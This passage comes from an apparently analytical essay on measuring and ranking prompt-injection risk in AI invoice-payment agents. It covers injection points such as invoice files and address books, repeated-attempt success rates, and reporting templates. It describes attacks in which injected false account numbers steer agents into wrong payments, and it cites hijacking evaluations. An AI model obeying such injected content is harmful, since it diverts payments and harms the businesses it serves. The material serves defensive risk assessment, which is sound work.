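| Injection point | Access | Exposure | Adoption | Effect | Product without access | Product with access |
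|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Invoice file | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | **0.012** |
| Researcher's summary | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.9 | **0.63** | 0.0063 |
| Address book | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.0096 |

When attackers' access is taken into account, the invoice file has the highest risk of the four, at 1.2% a year if an attacker with access makes one attempt. The researcher's summary has the lowest risk, though a company that looked only at the test results would protect it first.

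Severity can change the order again. A false account number on an invoice might divert one payment of €4,800, while one in the address book diverts every payment until someone notices. If someone notices after three payments, the expected loss is €138 a year for the address book and €58 for the invoice file.

Some harms are hard to quantify. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, score failures from 1 for a read-only task to 5 for an irreversible action, then multiply the score by the failure rate. This treats a wrong bank transfer as five times as bad as a failed lookup, which is arbitrary. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tie each of four severity levels to a response. For example, a catastrophic failure stops automated processing, and a critical one goes to a person before anyone relies on the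 result. Tying severity to a response seems safer when nobody can justify the numerical scores.

### How fragile the ranking is

If the access figure for the address book is 3% instead of 2%, its product rises to 0.0144 and the address book replaces the invoice file as the worst point. The summary becomes the worst point if its access figure rises from 1% to 2%. Few companies could tell those figures apart, and injection tests don't measure them.

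The test results are uncertain too. Suppose the invoice file's 0.12 comes from 25 runs, 3 of which ended in a wrong payment. The 95% Wilson interval is 4% to 30%. Multiplying that interval by an access figure of 0.10 gives a range of 0.4% to 3.0%, which includes the estimates for all the other points.

Reporting where the ranking changes is therefore more useful. The address book ranks above the invoice file when its access figure exceeds 2.5%. The company can then find out who can edit the address book and whether suppliers' passwords protect it, which is easier than justifying a precise probability.

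### Average and worst case

For accidental faults, the right summary is an average weighted by how often faults occur at each point. Suppose accidental faults had the same effects as the attacks in the table. If they occurred equally often at all four points, 32% would end in a wrong payment. If 60% occurred on the supplier's page, 30% in the invoice file and 5% at each of the other two points, only 12% would.

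If an attacker can choose where to inject, the right summary is the highest success rate among the points that attacker can reach. An attacker who can only send invoices succeeds 12% of the time, while one who can also edit the address book succeeds 48% of the time. This comparison uses the products that leave out the probability of access, because a fraudster who is already in the address book no longer faces the 2% chance of getting there. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) likewise uses the score of the easiest route when an attacker has several routes to a goal, and it scores the impact separately.

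Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If a fraudster sent one false invoice a month, each with a 12% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a year would be 1 − 0.88¹², or 78%, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this effect on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, so the average combined very different harms.

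An attacker may also inject content at several points in the same run. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, the attack succeeded on 12 of 20 tasks at the most effective position, and on 15 of 20 at one or more of the five positions. Rashidi treats this 75% as the worst case, in which an attacker injects content into every tool result. But the figure combines separate runs, which gave the attack five chances to succeed on each task, and no run contained all five injections.

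### Why the highest measured rate is too high

As in the quick first round of tests described earlier, chance makes some injection points look worse than they are, so the highest measured rate tends to be too high. If every point has a true success rate of 10% and the tester makes 20 runs at each, the highest measured rate will average 17% with four points and 22% with twelve.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their 2007 correction to the paper puts the average overstatement for three equal options at 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The overstatement shrinks when the true values differ, to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

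The overstatement gets worse if a tester keeps improving an attack on the same few tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied a similar process, where models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring version. The final score exceeded the accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the starting and final versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the measured gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

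Whether the overstatement matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that someone who only has to pick the best option doesn't need an accurate value for it. A company choosing which point to fix first can often use the raw ranking, as long as every point had about the same number of runs. Points with few runs have noisier rates, so they tend to fill both ends of the ranking, which Arbuzov (2026) lists in *Decision System Engineering* as a known effect of such selection. A company that must stay below a fixed limit does need an accurate value, so it needs new runs at the worst-looking point.

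Weak payloads cause the opposite error, which can be much larger. When CAISI and British colleagues designed attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best success rate rose from 11% to 81%. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so overfitting doesn't explain the rise. Correcting the 11% downwards for noise would have made it even more misleading.

### ReliabilityBench's combined score

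In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta defines R(k, ε, λ) as the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts, where ε sets how heavily the tester rewords the request and λ sets how often tool calls fail. Gupta integrates R over all three variables to get a single score, the surface volume, which can hide how R changes with each variable.

The comparison covers two kinds of agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct and Reflexion. Reflexion is a version of ReAct that reflects on its failures and revises its approach.

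| | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Surface volume | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| Success with the original wording | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Success with heavier rewording | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Drop in success caused by faults | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Recoveries from faults | 38 of 47 | 35 of 52 |

Gupta concludes that the simpler agent is more robust. It does better in every row, but each success rate comes from 80 runs, and the agents differ by one successful run with the original wording and three with heavier rewording. Those differences could be chance, as could the difference in recoveries.

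The experiment measured only k = 2, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, so the surface volume can't be the integral in the definition. Each agent was tested on 120 combinations of task and condition. If the score is the share of these in which both attempts succeeded, ReAct's score corresponds to 108 combinations and Reflexion's to 105.

The average also doesn't show how agents perform under the hardest conditions. Gupta reports a rate of 84.0% with heavier rewording and faults together, compared with 96.9% with neither. The 84.0% is more relevant to a company whose tools often fail. Because the faults hit tool calls at random, the score doesn't show where an agent is vulnerable. It also doesn't show how bad the failures were. An agent that fails to book a flight scores the same as one that books and pays for the wrong flight.

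Even the breakdown by type of fault should be read with care. Gupta finds that rate limits do the most harm, with a success rate of 93.75% against 96.25% for a mixture of faults, but that is a difference of two runs, 75 successes out of 80 instead of 77.

### Choosing a fix and deciding on deployment

Fixing the worst injection point does not always reduce the total risk the most. Adding the four products with access gives a total risk of about 3.7% a year. Making the invoice file completely safe would reduce this to 2.5%. Suppose the company instead phones the supplier before paying into any new account, and this stops nine out of ten wrong payments wherever the false account number came from. The total would fall to about 0.4%, and the company would not need to know which injection point was worst.

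An attacker may also change plans after a fix, which makes the weighted total less reliable. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticize a similar formula that multiplies the probability of attack, the probability of success and the consequence. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. The defender can protect strongly against one or weakly against both. If the attacker just picks the attack more likely to succeed, the defender should protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, splitting the defence saves 576,000 lives on average instead of 540,000. A fraudster could similarly send a small invoice with a new account number to find out whether the payer accepts it.

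Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach a related result in *Nature plays with dice* for defending several sites with a limited budget. The best policy against chance events is to concentrate spending where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread spending to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. For the invoice agents, concentrated spending suits typing mistakes and missing pages. Against fraud, the company should keep lowering the highest attack success rate among the points a fraudster can reach.

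The company needs to set a limit for deployment before testing, or it may be tempted to choose one that its agents happen to meet. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) recommends basing the limit on the cost of evaluation and the operational risk, and calling a comparison unresolved if the budget runs out before the results settle it. Suppose the company allows false invoices to succeed at most 5% of the time. The interval of 4% to 30% includes this limit, so the result is unresolved. The company could still deploy the agents if a person approves each payment.

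### Whether more runs are worth their price

More runs are worth doing only if their results could change what the company does. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a version of this in *Reliability of AI Agents*, showing that an evaluation has no value if repairs can't depend on its results, however many runs it includes.

Suppose a check on changes to the address book would cost €4,000 a year and stop every attack there. Suppose also that an attacker who got in could redirect many suppliers' payments and take €500,000. With the access, exposure and effect figures from the table, the expected loss without the check is

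0.02 × 0.8 × adoption × 1.0 × €500,000 = €8,000 × adoption

The check is therefore worth buying if the adoption rate is above 50%. The estimate from the early runs is 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the tester thinks there is a 75% chance that the true rate is 70% and a 25% chance that it is 30%.

Without more runs, the company should buy the check, because it would prevent an expected loss of €4,800. But if the true rate is 30%, the check prevents a loss of only €2,400 and the company wastes €1,600. Knowing the true rate would avoid this waste in a quarter of cases, so it is worth 0.25 × €1,600, or €400. More runs at this point can't be worth more than that, however many there are.

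The company can gain much of the €400 with a few runs. The table assumes that each run costs €10, which is within the range Bhardwaj estimates for complex runs, and that the company updates its probabilities correctly from the results.

| Extra runs | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €174 | €50 | €124 |
| 10 | €283 | €100 | €183 |
| 20 | €360 | €200 | €160 |
| 50 | €398 | €500 | −€102 |

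About 10 runs would be sensible here. But if the access figure is really 1%, the check isn't worth adding at either adoption rate, and if it is 5%, the check is worth adding at both, so in either case the extra runs wouldn't change the decision. Spending an afternoon finding out who can edit the address book might be more useful than any of the options in the rows above.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's method allocates runs automatically. It samples a plausible failure rate for each task based on the evidence so far, multiplies it by the task's impact score and runs the task with the highest result. They tested it by replaying 824 recorded runs of an airline agent. With a budget of 50 runs, the failures it found, weighted by impact, added up to 86% of the largest possible total, compared with 25% when they spread the runs evenly. A much simpler rule, which mostly picked the task with the highest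 impact times observed failure rate, reached 82%.

Their total counts a failure each time it occurs, even on the same task, so a method that repeats one disastrous task 40 times can score very well. For the invoice agents, most of those repeats would be of no further use once the company had decided to fix the problem.

Testing may instead aim to find kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for stopping the tests when the chance that the next task reveals a new kind of failure is reliably below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds for tasks that resemble those in deployment, or differ from them in a known way. It does not cover an attacker who looks for unusual tasks.

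### What to report for each injection point

A success rate is hard to use without knowing the conditions under which it was measured. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they describe comparable attackers, use the same definition of success and combine attempts in the same way. For example, the invoice file's success rate against the same payer is 12% for one attempt and 78% for twelve.

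A rate's name may not show what it measures. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found an "injection success rate" that measures how often hostile records enter an agent's memory, whether or not the agent ever acts on them. The survey also recommends reporting how well the agent does its legitimate work under the same attack. Otherwise, a payment agent that refuses every invoice would look perfectly safe.

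Results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito followed an agent that conducts job interviews and found that, after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software release, though they consider this estimate imprecise. Two of their human reviewers also differed by 0.79 standard deviations when scoring the same batches, so changing reviewers between two injection points could look like a difference between the points.

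Existing templates cover many of the necessary items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks for the threshold, whether the developer fixed it in advance, the grading method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds the attacker's capabilities, the agent's tools and safeguards, and the settings needed to repeat the test. Adapted to a single injection point, the list might look like this:

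| Item | Example for the invoice file |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | Anyone who can email an invoice; 10% a year, with a plausible range of 5% to 20% |
| Payload | False account number; five wordings, written without seeing the payer's replies |
| Place and method | First reading of the file; fresh runs |
| System and date | Versions of the models, instructions, tools and checks; dates of the runs |
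| Exposure | 25 of 25 runs |
| Adoption | 5 of 25 exposed runs |
| Effect on the output | 3 wrong payments; 12% of runs, 95% interval 4% to 30% |
| Legitimate work under attack | 20 correct payments; 2 invoices left unpaid |
| Clean runs | 25 correct payments out of 25 |
| Attempts | One per run; every run counted |
| Judges | Script for payments; two people for adoption |
| Severity | €4,800, limited to one payment |
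| Limit and verdict | At most 5%, set before testing; unresolved |
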